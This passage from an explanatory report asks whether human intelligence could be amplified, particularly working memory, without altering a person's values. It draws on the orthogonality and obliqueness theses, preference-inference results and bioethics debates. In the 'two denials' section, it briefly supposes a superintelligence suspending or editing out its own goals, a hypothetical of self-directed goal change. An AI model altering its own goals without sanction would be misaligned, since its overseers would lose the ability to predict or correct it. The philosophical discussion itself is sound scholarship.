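# Can human intelligence be increased without changing human values?

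## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Human intelligence amplification is the attempt to make people better at thinking than nature and schooling have made them. Proposed methods include drugs, electrical brain stimulation, brain-computer implants, transplanted neurons, and gene editing or selection. Much of the debate concerns whether any of these would work and who would get them. Another worry is that they might also change what people want. If the same brain tissue produces both thinking and wanting, no procedure could improve one without changing the other.

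Other parts of thinking seem more like tools, separate from a person's values. The usual example is working memory, which holds and manipulates a small amount of information for seconds while a person thinks. When someone loses track of a long argument, or forgets one drawback of a plan while weighing another, others don't usually take the lapse as a sign of what that person cares about. A larger working memory might simply let someone pursue the same goals with fewer mistakes.

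### Goals, capacity and the line between them

A final value is something a person wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Suppose a nurse works night shifts for the extra pay, and wants the pay so that her children will have an easier life. If she has no further reason for wanting that, her children's welfare is the final value. Only a change in final values counts as goal change, so she would not have changed her goals if she left the night shifts for a better-paid day job.

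In this question, "intelligence" means optimisation capacity, which is how well an agent finds and carries out actions that achieve its goals, whatever they are. By this definition, a saint and a poisoner can be equally intelligent. This is in line with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. But intelligence and values may be hard to separate in a human brain, even though the definition separates them.

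The line between intelligence and values is hard to draw even in a definition. TsviBT's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is existential risk) defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems where thinking is the bottleneck, rather than strength or money. The definition excludes kindness, agreeableness, emotional regulation and determination, but it includes empathy and both the ability and the "inclination" for political charisma. Empathy is partly skill at reading people and partly caring what happens to them, so a treatment that increased it could easily change both. For practical purposes, TsviBT falls back on IQ because it is easy to measure.

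A modular augmentation is an addition that raises capacity without causing goal change. People's final values shift over the years even without implants, so testing whether an addition caused a change means comparing the person with how they would have been over the same years without it. Nobody can observe that directly.

A modular change is not necessarily beneficial, either. TsviBT gives the analogy of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. The result is a disaster, even though what the child wants has not changed.

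### What working memory holds

According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, George Miller estimated that working memory holds seven chunks, plus or minus two, and Nelson Cowan later revised the figure to four, plus or minus one. A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one, as most people treat the four digits of 1945 as a single date. The contents of working memory fade after roughly 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them, which can preserve them indefinitely.

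Rehearsal also inflates the measurements. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) describes a study in which Chen and Cowan prevented participants from silently repeating the words they had to remember. Participants then recalled about three chunks, however long the list was, and a well-learned pair of words took up no more room than a single word.

The usual estimate of working memory capacity is about four items, though researchers disagree about what that number measures. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025) describes two views. Slot theorists hold that memory has a fixed number of places, each of which stores one item precisely, and that people guess about anything that did not get a place. Resource theorists think the number of items is unlimited, but that all of them draw on one shared pool, so each added item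 makes the others less precise. The dispute affects what it would mean to enlarge working memory. An augmented person would gain a fifth and a sixth place if the slot theorists are right, whereas if the resource theorists are right, the person already holds all the considerations imprecisely, and a larger pool would make them more precise.

Neither account mentions what the person wants, which is largely why working memory seems safe to enlarge. The 2026 forum post *working memory expansion* proposes a brain implant that would pick out the patterns of activity that make up the items in working memory and replay them later when they became relevant. A simpler approach would be to add more copies of whatever brain structure stores the contents, which ought to store more. But the author thinks physics rules out enlarging the immediately accessible store, so the implant would serve as a slower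 second store behind it. The proposal starts from a guess that working memory is separable from the rest of thinking. Evolution has produced some tidy structures, such as the orderly maps of sight and touch across the brain's surface, and perhaps working memory has similar regularities. The post contrasts the implant with adding general processing power by growing an artificial network to do what extra neurons would do, which it rates as more flexible but more likely to make values drift. The author is around 30% confident that the proposed kind of working-memory augmentation would be extremely productive by itself, but gives no matching estimate of the chance that it would leave values unchanged.

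### The case that upgrades would move the goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2009 that the human brain has no part that one can safely upgrade in isolation. He reasoned that each part of the brain evolved alongside the others, so it is adapted to the rest of the brain as it was. Selection over thousands of generations reliably produces robustness only against disturbances that actually occurred. A brain copes well with the loss of a single neuron, but its evolutionary history gives much less reason to expect it to cope with the sudden enlargement of one region.

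Yudkowsky took psychosis as a sign of how narrow the safe range is. On the hypotheses current at the time, a slight excess of one neurotransmitter in one place, or a shortage of another elsewhere, could be enough to convince an ordinary student that everyone around him belonged to a conspiracy. (His anatomical example was Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that leaves children fearlessly sociable and poor at arithmetic.)

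The risk may also grow as changes accumulate. If one change works, the next has to work in a brain that is already outside its ancestral range, and by the sixth, the earlier changes may have used up whatever tolerance the brain had. Yudkowsky pictured people upgrading themselves by trial and error, racing to become clever enough to do the next upgrade properly before the damage becomes too great. They risk breaking their brains and, in his words, "mutating your will". A broken brain would often be obvious, though he thought some forms of madness might take a while to surface. People might never notice that their will had changed, because their goals could shift a little at a time as their emotional balance altered, and the same process would be changing the judgement they need to notice it.

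The best-supported part of this claim is about breakage, since psychosis shows that small chemical disturbances can wreck a person's thinking. Psychosis is much weaker evidence for the possibility at issue, that a disturbance could raise someone's capacity and at the same time give them new final values while they otherwise function well. Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently advanced AI could upgrade one thing while adjusting the five things that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those, and he gave even unassisted tinkering some chance of success. He objected to people who talked about becoming a hundred times as smart as if it only required scaling up. He thought a jump of that size, made all at once, would amount to erasing the person and replacing them with someone else.

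### How much the size of the change matters

Sixteen years later, Yudkowsky was recommending human enhancement. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a halt to the race towards superintelligent AI. In the meantime, they want humanity to try, among other things, making some people smarter, so that those people might solve the alignment problem, which is how to build AI with the goals its makers intended. They write on the book's website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, that augmented humans pose no major "human alignment" problem.

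Their reason is that the smartest people now alive have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else, and that somewhat smarter people would still have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind researchers one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann, who would not have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger. They add that the candidates should be visibly altruistic from the start, the enhancement should go slowly, and the work should happen within an institution with well-designed incentives. They concede that even then it would be difficult, as it ordinarily is, to get powerful people to act for others, and that a power grab would be possible.

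The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern increases of different sizes. The 2009 position concerned a leap far beyond any human brain that had existed, while the 2025 proposal is for a step just beyond the human range. Someone slightly smarter than von Neumann would have a brain whose parts are in nearly the same proportions as parts that have already worked together in a real person.

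*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (TsviBT, 2024) sets the goal at many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that chance would produce about once in a trillion births. It is unclear whether "slightly" stretches that far. The overview advises against going higher because changing the process that creates humans carries many risks. Only somewhat more than a hundred billion people have ever lived, so probably no one has reached seven standard deviations, and reassurance drawn from existing geniuses is already an extrapolation at that level.

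The risk to values depends on the method as well as the size of the increase. TsviBT's overview rates value drift as a much greater danger in brain emulation (running a copied brain on a computer) than in the other approaches it covers. The structures below the cortex carry much of what people value, and their physiology is more varied than the cortex's, so modellers would find them harder to copy accurately and would be tempted to fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. By the same reasoning, shifting an embryo's genes towards variants already found in clever people departs less from known human biology than an implant with no counterpart in nature, even if both add the same number of IQ points.

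One tension remains. Yudkowsky and Soares count slowness as a safeguard, whereas the concern in 2009 was that gradual change would let a shift in goals go unnoticed. Both are probably right. Slow enhancement gives colleagues time to see a change, but it also means the augmented person never suddenly feels different. The protection therefore has to come from the colleagues, who would need to know what to look for.

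### An objection, and an exception for speed

A commenter on TsviBT's overview doubted that starting from humans helps at all. The commenter wrote that AI alignment is hard because there is no obvious way to scale up intelligence while keeping preferences fixed, and that the same is true of human intelligence. But the commenter thought the plan might be fine if it improved only processing speed.

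The exception for speed makes intuitive sense, because a mind that only runs faster has the same thoughts in the same order, but sooner. Other improvements give a person thoughts they would never otherwise have had.

The objection is correct that there are no guarantees, since nobody has a proven method for people or for machines. That does not mean the two are equally likely to go wrong. An AI developer has to get the right values into a system that starts with none. Enlarging a person's memory may still be hard, but it is a smaller job because it only requires not disturbing values that are already there.

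The exception for speed does not fit working memory well, because weighing five considerations together can lead to a different conclusion from weighing three, not just a faster one. Another commenter on the same overview grouped working memory with stored knowledge and raw calculation as a "plug-in", which suggests treating it like speed. The commenter thought plug-ins would be easier to supply than better critical thinking or philosophy, which would mean upgrading the core.

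### Three routes from more capacity to a different choice

Suppose a person has to choose between two options with five consequences each. By the person's own values, the consequences of option A are worth +5, +1, 0, −3 and −4, and those of option B are worth +1 each. The consequences come to mind in that order. The person adds up as many as working memory can hold and takes the option with the higher total.

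| Consequences held in mind | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | B |
| 5 | −1 | 5 | B |

Someone who can hold three consequences in mind scores A at 6 and B at 3, and picks A. Someone with the same values who can hold five scores A at −1 and B at 5, and picks B. The expressed preference (what a person chooses or says they want) has reversed, although the value of each consequence is unchanged. It reverses between three items and four, which is roughly where estimates of human capacity lie, so one extra item could be enough.

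A friend who saw only the choices could mistake this for goal change. A different person might keep all five consequences in mind easily but care little about losses, multiplying each loss by some small weight *w*. Option A is then worth 6 − 7*w* and option B is worth 5, so this person picks A whenever *w* is below one seventh. If a treatment raised *w* to 1, the choice would also switch from A to B, but here a final value would have changed. We could tell the two people apart by giving each a written list of the consequences before any treatment. The forgetful one would switch to B, and the one who cares little about losses would stay with A.

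The order in which things come to mind also affects the choice. If the two losses had come first, followed by the zero, a person with room for three would have scored A at −7 and chosen B from the start. An implant that altered the order could therefore reverse the choice without changing the size of the store or the person's values.

Extra capacity can change a choice through better reasoning alone, without changing any goals. Yudkowsky feared a more direct effect in 2009, in which the alteration that adds the capacity also disturbs the circuits that do the valuing, as when *w* changes.

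The remaining way that raising intelligence could change values is through learning. Suppose an operation changes none of the patient's final values at the time. The patient can now follow a fugue in five voices, or a proof that was once too complicated to enjoy, and after some years loves such things for their own sake and has less patience for old friends. TsviBT includes several influences of this sort in a list of possible reasons to fear amplification, not all of which TsviBT believes. Clever people may be drawn to particular kinds of activity, people who know they are enhanced may think of themselves differently, and a society may be worse at instilling its values in minds far outside the usual range.

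If the patient would not have acquired the new values without the operation, this is goal change too, and the augmentation was not modular. By that standard, learning to read would also count as goal change and would not be modular. The learning route differs from direct disturbance mostly in its timing. A love of fugues takes years to form and would probably outlast the removal of the implant, whereas a value that depends on altered circuitry could appear within days of switching the device on and disappear when it is switched off.

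## Philosophical arguments about goals and intelligence

Philosophers and AI researchers have debated whether a mind's intelligence limits what it can want. Most of them were writing about machines, and they usually start from the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about which minds could exist. Whether a brain implant would change an existing person's values is a different question.

### What the orthogonality thesis covers

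In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. He thought agents could exist at more or less every point, with a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complex motivations, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals, which is close to optimisation capacity.

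Yudkowsky's version, which Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* sets out, comes in two strengths. The weak form is essentially Bostrom's claim. The strong form adds that an intelligent agent needs no special complication or defect to have a particular goal: pursuing the goal intelligently is only as hard as the goal itself. The supporting thought experiment imagines aliens who credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip that humans make. People would have no particular trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips. A mind could therefore do the same reasoning without payment, because it wanted paperclips. (Some goals defeat everyone, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.)

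Modular augmentation requires that a particular person can become more intelligent without their values changing, and neither form of the thesis implies that. Even if this is possible for some minds, that person's values may depend on the parts of the mind that augmentation would alter.

Defenders of the thesis accept this limit. Arbital notes that some agent designs can only care about certain kinds of things, and that some agents' apparent goals may shift as they become more intelligent. Stuart Armstrong states in *General Purpose Intelligence* that he is not trying to show that goals and intelligence vary freely within one agent over time. The case nearest to human augmentation is a digital copy of a human brain that is then made more intelligent. Bostrom thinks the copy might keep the original person's motivations, but warns that the enhancement could easily corrupt them.

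Armstrong notes that great scientists have ranged from the humanitarian (Darwin) to the vindictive (Newton), and from the political left (Oppenheimer) to the right (von Neumann). High intelligence evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same values. But these scientists also differed in their genes and upbringings, so we can't infer from the comparison what Newton would have wanted if he had been even more intelligent.

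His argument from Oracles is more useful here. An Oracle is a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if someone took a certain action. If an agent of ordinary human ability consulted an Oracle before each decision, it could ask what each option would lead to and pick the one that best served its goal. The pair would then pursue the agent's original goal with superhuman intelligence. The goal would survive because the Oracle would only supply predictions, and the agent would still make the choices. A memory implant would be modular if it similarly gave the person more information to consider without changing how they weighed it. Whether the human brain has a place to attach such an implant is an anatomical question.

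### Two denials that wanting and thinking come apart

While working on a project related to brain emulation, David Dalrymple rejected the idea that a mind can be divided into a part that reasons and a part that wants. He thought a superintelligence with a compulsion to make paperclips would suspend the compulsion while it developed mining and space travel, or edit the compulsion out.

Delaying paperclip production to build mines is no evidence of a changed goal, since anyone who wanted as many paperclips as possible would do the same. Editing out the compulsion to make paperclips would change the goal, but a mind that cares about paperclips has a reason to avoid that. Arbital makes the same point with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. A patient could likewise protect her values by refusing the operation, but only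 if she knew in advance what it would do to them. Bostrom adds that people sometimes accept such changes willingly. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake.

Dalrymple was more confident about humans, who he said certainly don't divide into an intelligent part and a part with the goals. His evidence was akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. For example, a smoker who sincerely wants to quit may still light a cigarette. She may have two final values, health and the pleasure of smoking, and have acted on the second. Or she may have one settled value and too little self-control to act on it. In that case she lacks an ability, and better self-control would serve a goal she already has. Akrasia shows that it is hard to infer people's goals from their actions, but not that they have no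 goals apart from their abilities.

He also doubted that anyone could define an arbitrary entity's goals, except trivially, as whatever the entity ends up causing. We need a definition that allows an entity to fail to achieve its goals, because under the trivial one every mistake would count as a goal. A woman who boarded the wrong train would have wanted to go to the wrong city, and no augmentation that altered anyone's behaviour could be modular.

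The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen makes a more developed case against separation in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). Most of the paper is about AI, but it starts with living things. Organisms carry internal stand-ins for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The taste is a valuation, since the animal dislikes it, and also an implicit prediction that eating the berry leads to illness. Heylighen argues that knowledge and values evolved together in this way, and that prediction and valuation are inseparable in practice.

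Heylighen also makes a computational argument. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, which gives 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. Nobody can examine them all, and ordinary life offers far more options than chess. A mind can think effectively only if it has some way to pick out what is relevant. Heylighen thinks that values provide this, and that an intelligence without them would never get past listing the possibilities.

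He is probably right that a working intelligence needs some values, but more intelligence doesn't necessarily bring different ones. Eyes and hands also evolved together, and glasses improve a person's sight without changing her hands. And the values that narrow a search are mostly instrumental. As a chess player improves, she is drawn to quiet moves she used to ignore, so her sense of what is promising has changed a great deal, but she still wants to win.

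Heylighen thinks people have many partly independent evaluators, such as fear, hunger and fairness, rather than a single scale on which they score everything. In his view, these evaluators often conflict, and people resolve the conflicts through conscious thought. A larger working memory might let more of the evaluators affect a decision at once, and so change the decision without changing any of the evaluators.

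### Obliqueness, and the reply that only beliefs changed

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that some parts of a mind change as it becomes more intelligent, but don't become the same in every mind. Minds therefore don't tend to divide into values that intelligence leaves unchanged and beliefs that converge as intelligence increases. She calls this the obliqueness thesis. It lies between the view that goals have nothing to do with intelligence and the view, which she calls the diagonality thesis, that all minds approach the same goals as they become more intelligent.

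The usual reply is that the beliefs changed and the values only seemed to. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a model that makes this precise. An agent has credences, which are degrees of belief, and intrinsic utilities, which measure how much the agent ultimately cares about each way things might turn out. Together they fix how desirable everything else is. In a simple version, the desirability of an action A is

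U(A) = Σ Cr(w | A) × V(w),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *w*, Cr(w | A) is the credence that *w* will happen if the agent does A, and V(w) is the intrinsic utility of *w*. Learning changes Cr, so U changes too, and the person wants different things. If V stays the same, her final values haven't moved.

Taylor's argument from changing concepts is that people state their values in terms of what they think exists, and as they learn more, they replace those terms with new ones that may not match the old. She compares this to finding that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways, so you have to bend the old floor plan to line it up with the new one.

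The LessWrong discussion *which values are stable under ontology* contains a good answer for the easy cases, which is that people still valued each other after learning that a person is a collection of atoms rather than an immortal soul. They restated what they valued in the new terms. This answer works because almost everything people loved about one another was still there.

This reply works less well when the thing a person values turns out not to exist. Suppose a man cares above all that his grandfather's soul is at peace, and then stops believing in souls. He might transfer that care to the family's memory of his grandfather, to his living relatives, or to nothing. His new belief doesn't determine which, so something other than belief must. One suggestion in the same discussion is that values might be, by definition, whatever survives a change of concepts. That definition would make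 the reply true, but only by making it true of any change. A slightly larger working memory wouldn't by itself overturn anyone's beliefs about what exists. Changes of this kind would come later, through what the person went on to learn.

Taylor also argues from symmetry. People who think hard about ethics tend to notice that two things they treat differently are alike in every way that seems to matter, and they adjust. A person may think that being herself depends on being made of these particular atoms, until she considers that an identical arrangement of other atoms would be the same in every respect she can name. Taylor observes that arguments like this find more acceptance among people who have thought longer about the issues. (Those may also be the people who liked such arguments to begin with.)

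A hypothetical donor gives generously to sick children in her own town and nothing to sick children abroad. She then realises that distance is the only difference between them and starts giving to both. On one reading, only her beliefs changed: she always cared about sick children and had failed to see what followed. But noticing the symmetry gives her a reason only to treat the two groups alike, which she could do by giving to neither. If she had always cared about all of them, that would explain why she chose to give to both. If she had cared only about local children and later came to care about those abroad, her final values changed. Some evidence could come from asking what she would have done earlier if shown both cases at once. If she would have helped both, the insight only corrected an oversight.

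In population ethics, many people accept each premise of an argument for the repugnant conclusion but reject the conclusion itself, which is that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Clearer thinking shows them that they must give up a belief or value, but not which one. A person with more working memory would presumably notice more of these conflicts, because she could keep more of her commitments in mind at once.

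Taylor's argument from the messiness of the brain concerns people most directly. She sees no sign of a value component that reflection and language don't affect. Anything that looks like one may resemble the value function in deep Q-learning, an AI training method in which a network learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Those estimates mix facts about the world with the system's goals. People also revise their values by talking and reading, and the same person can describe altruism as a means to her own happiness one year and as an end in itself the next, yet behave much the same in both.

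Her comparison partly supports the reply she meant it to defeat. In Q-learning, the estimates keep changing, but the reward signal they estimate can stay fixed. If people are similar, much of what looks like changing values is learning how to get something fixed. But it is hard to say what that fixed thing would be. It might be a small set of primitive signals, such as pain, sweetness and the approval of others. Those are probably stable, but they leave out most of what people say they live for. If final values include justice or a friend's happiness, as most people would insist, then they include things people learned to care about, and learning can revise them.

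Taylor anticipated the objection about beliefs and answers it with a mathematical model called logical induction. The model runs a betting market among a growing number of computer programs to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved. Some of these statements can never be proved or disproved, so the probabilities the market eventually settles on for them are partly arbitrary, as a value might be. Yet the market's probabilities for these statements also keep changing as it becomes more consistent. Taylor therefore finds no fixed part that could play the role of V. The model shows that reasoning can take a form that doesn't divide neatly into fixed and changing parts. But it is another claim about a possible mind, and is no better evidence about human brains than the orthogonality thesis.

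Decision theory can also allow an agent's values to change. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends a standard theory of choice so that agents can refine their values as well as their beliefs. It takes the classic result that a rational agent benefits, on average, from free information, and proves a counterpart for values. The theorem gives people a reason to welcome some changes to their values. It gives them little reason to welcome an implant that just made its owner stop caring about other people's losses, because that would not be a refinement.

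Obliqueness does not specify how strongly values and intelligence are linked. Taylor roughly guesses that they are about three degrees from perfectly aligned, though she says it is unclear what the number measures. She suggests accepting modest increases in intelligence while looking for ways to limit value drift.

### Trading beliefs against values

The reply that only beliefs changed assumes that we can tell beliefs from values. We often can't do this from someone's choices alone, because a change in her utilities can offset a change in her probabilities and leave her choices the same.

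A person who thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 6 to her if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, and leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. Taking it has an expected value of ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4, and leaving it has ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, so she leaves it at home. She can also be described as thinking rain is twice as likely as dry weather, with probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓, and valuing each outcome in the rain half as much. The expected values are then 2.67 and 3.33, each two thirds of what it was, so she still leaves the umbrella at home.

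Watching how she responds to evidence doesn't help. Say she owns a barometer that is twice as likely to fall when rain is coming as when it isn't. The table shows both descriptions of her before and after the barometer falls.

| Description | Probability of rain | Umbrella, if rain / dry | No umbrella, if rain / dry | Expected value with umbrella | Expected value without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
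| Original | 1/2 | 6 / 2 | 0 / 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Rescaled | 2/3 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 10 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Original, after the barometer falls | 2/3 | 6 / 2 | 0 / 10 | 4.67 | 3.33 |
| Rescaled, after the barometer falls | 4/5 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 10 | 2.8 | 2 |

Both versions of her now take the umbrella. An onlooker who didn't know about the barometer could also explain the switch by supposing that she still thinks rain and dry weather equally likely but now cares twice as much about everything that happens to her in the rain. The umbrella would then be worth 7 and going without it 5, so she would switch because her values had changed.

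Abram Demski, who discussed this trade-off in *probability is real and value is complex*, draws the practical lesson that an agent can estimate how good every event would be without containing a separate utility function. Taylor uses the trade-off to argue for obliqueness. Nobody thinks beliefs are independent of intelligence, she argues, so if beliefs and values are interchangeable, values probably aren't independent of it either. She considers this weaker than her argument that smarter agents tend to have more consistent preferences. She also points out that the paperclip thought experiment relies on the same exchange, because in it we imagine a belief about aliens in place of a desire for paperclips.

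Two descriptions of a person can predict the same choices but differ about what is happening in her head. If we assume that a dollar is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one, we can tell them apart by offering her bets on the weather. At even odds, she will expect to break even if she thinks the probability of rain is ½, and will bet on rain if she thinks it is ⅔. Without the assumption, the bets can't distinguish the descriptions, because under the rescaled description money won in the rain is worth only half as much to her. The assumption is reasonable, but it is about her values, which are what we were trying to find out.

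### Why behaviour cannot separate wanting from planning

The umbrella example assumed that the person chooses well by her own standards. People often don't, which makes the problem much worse. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a person's policy as everything she would do in every situation. It treats the policy as the result of a reward function, which scores how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. If *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner and π the policy, then p(R) = π.

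Their first result has a one-line proof. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. A person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Watching her for longer can't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

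Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out such an odd planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and find that this favours the absurd ones. Beyond the code that describes her behaviour, a program needs very little to state that she wants nothing and acts by reflex, that she wants exactly what she does at every moment, or that she wants the opposite and fails every time. A realistic account has to include a great deal about her biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to quantify that difference. For any realistic account, there is also another of about the same length that reverses both the wants and the planner. The proofs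 assume a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture based on informal arguments.

The person in the earlier example chose option A when she could hold three consequences in mind and chooses B now that she can hold five. Her planner may have improved while her values stayed the same. The operation may instead have changed her values without improving her planner. Or she may have wanted A then and B now, and been perfectly rational both times. All three explanations fit her choices, so we can't tell from her choices alone which is correct.

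Armstrong and Mindermann apply their framework to interventions on the brain, including coercive surgery. They imagine a person who pursues one thing if left alone and another if someone has interfered with her. In one description, she has a reward function with two parts and gets what she wants either way. In another, her reward function never changes and the interference forces her to act against it. The second description seems to fit coercion better, but her behaviour is no better evidence for it than for the first.

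The earlier suggestion of giving a person a written list of the consequences before treatment has the same weakness. If she switches to B once she has the list, the obvious conclusion is that she had been forgetting things, but this assumes that a list helps people see what they want without changing it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. People routinely rely on them to judge that a friend has made a mistake, and they agree fairly often, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

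To infer people's preferences from their choices, researchers often assume that people mostly choose what they prefer and make random errors, which are rarer when the consequences are worse. Statistical models that separate noise in choices from preferences start from a similar assumption. But human errors are often systematic, and a model that allows only for random errors will treat a consistent bias as a preference. Researchers can instead model particular known biases, or start with the random-error model and adjust it to fit the data. For augmentation, a good assumption is that people's choices come closer to their values when they have more time or notes to consult. This could still be false for some people, such as those who find a long list confusing.

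Looking inside the head might also help reveal what someone wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a poker hand. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include another king and two tens, so she has a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which would give him four of a kind. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. These desires are opposites in this hand, but either could lead her to call.

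If Alice ran on computer code, a researcher could read the code to find out what she wanted. If the program estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was high, the researcher could conclude that she wanted the money. If it instead estimated the chance from Bob's manner and called when it was low, the researcher could conclude that she wanted Bob to win. This only works if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and patterns of brain activity have no names. A researcher who finds a pattern that tracks the chance of winning still has to work out whether Alice hopes for the win or dreads it. Anatomical models of where values are located in the brain can provide some of that interpretation.

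### Whether better thinking makes better people

Bioethicists have debated how cognitive enhancement would affect people's morals, and some fear the opposite of what Yudkowsky feared in 2009. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement would be dangerous if people's moral motivation didn't improve with it. They reasoned that it is easier to do great harm than great good, and that scientific progress keeps giving more people the means of mass killing. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, the expected number of killers is 0.001 when a thousand people can make one and 10 when ten million can, even if nobody's morals have worsened.

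Persson and Savulescu's argument requires intelligence and values to be at least partly independent. If greater intelligence reliably made people kinder, there would be much less to fear. They thought the most important moral dispositions are altruism and a sense of justice, which evolved in small groups and serve people poorly when the victims are distant or numerous. They wanted research into ways of strengthening these dispositions directly, by biological means if necessary. In this report's terms, they see modular augmentation as possible and as the source of the danger, and they propose deliberate goal change as the remedy.

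John Harris objected in 2011 that better reasoning is a large part of moral improvement, because much wrongdoing rests on false beliefs. Racists, for example, typically believe untrue things about the people they despise. Harris thought education and clearer thinking were the best known remedies. He was also wary of altering people's emotions directly, because this might take away their freedom to do wrong and, with it, much of the point of doing right.

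Most of what Harris describes is not a change in goals. Someone who abandons a prejudice because he learns that it is false may have the same final values as before, and an augmentation that helped him see his error could make him more intelligent without changing those values. Persson and Savulescu could accept that and still worry about people who fully understand that others are suffering but don't care enough to act.

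The two sides also mean somewhat different things by good reasoning. Bostrom discusses a man, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but Bostrom would still call the man intelligent if he planned skilfully around it. If cognitive enhancement only improves planning, it will make him better at scheduling pain for Tuesdays. It could give him a reason to drop the preference only if it also improved his judgement about what is worth wanting.

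A larger working memory could make one person less prejudiced, as Harris would expect, but not another, as Persson and Savulescu would expect. Imagine a landlord who turns away applicants from a minority group because he believes they don't pay their rent. If he could keep more of his past tenants in mind at once, he might notice that tenants from that group paid as reliably as everyone else, and change his policy. A landlord who turned them away because he disliked them would have no reason to change, and he might get better at thinking up excuses for turning them away.

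## Arguments from evolution and brain anatomy

If a larger working memory had no drawbacks, humans would probably have evolved one. This suggests that a larger memory has some hidden drawback, which might include a change in what we value. Evolutionary reasoning is fairly good at showing that a drawback exists, but poor at identifying it. We can learn more from anatomy, because it shows which parts of the brain would change and what else those parts do.

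### Algernon's law

Yudkowsky wrote in *Algernon's Law* (1996) that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which a laboratory mouse named Algernon becomes brilliant after an operation and then declines.

Mutations keep producing small variations in the human brain. If one of them made its carriers smarter and did no harm, they would tend to leave more descendants, and after enough generations nearly everyone would have it. An easy improvement that nobody has is therefore probably not as good as it looks. For example, some memory drugs raise levels of the neurotransmitter acetylcholine, and in 2009 Yudkowsky repeated Bostrom's question of why the brain doesn't already make more of it. Perhaps the extra acetylcholine uses up a limited store of memory, or makes people forget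 something else.

Yudkowsky offered the law as an engineer's rule of thumb, like Murphy's law, and expected the drawbacks to be mostly lost abilities. If a treatment led the brain to give one skill more neurons, those neurons would come from neighbouring skills, and the person would become a specialist with blind spots. He thought this method couldn't enlarge short-term memory, because the brain reassigns that space from moment to moment.

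One part of the 1996 proposal would probably have changed what people want. Yudkowsky guessed that particular emotions trigger particular abilities (despair prompts a search for causes, and frustration prompts new combinations of ideas), perhaps because reasoning evolved as an addition to an older emotional core. He suggested strengthening an ability by stimulating the matching emotion for years, starting in childhood. A person who grew up with artificially sustained frustration would be unlikely to develop the values she would otherwise have had. But this danger comes from stimulating emotions, which a memory implant needn't do.

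### Why evolution may have left room for improvement

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned the law into a test for proposed enhancements. They ask why, if a change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved it. They accept three kinds of answer, and all three could apply to a larger working memory.

The first argument is that trade-offs have changed since our ancestors were hunter-gatherers. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns it uses about 60%. Extra brain tissue was hard to sustain when food was scarce. A baby's head also had to fit through a pelvis narrow enough for walking upright. Many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections, so a bigger brain would cause them fewer problems than it would have caused their ancestors. Someone absorbed in a long chain of thought might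 also once have missed a predator, whereas the consequences of not paying attention are now usually minor.

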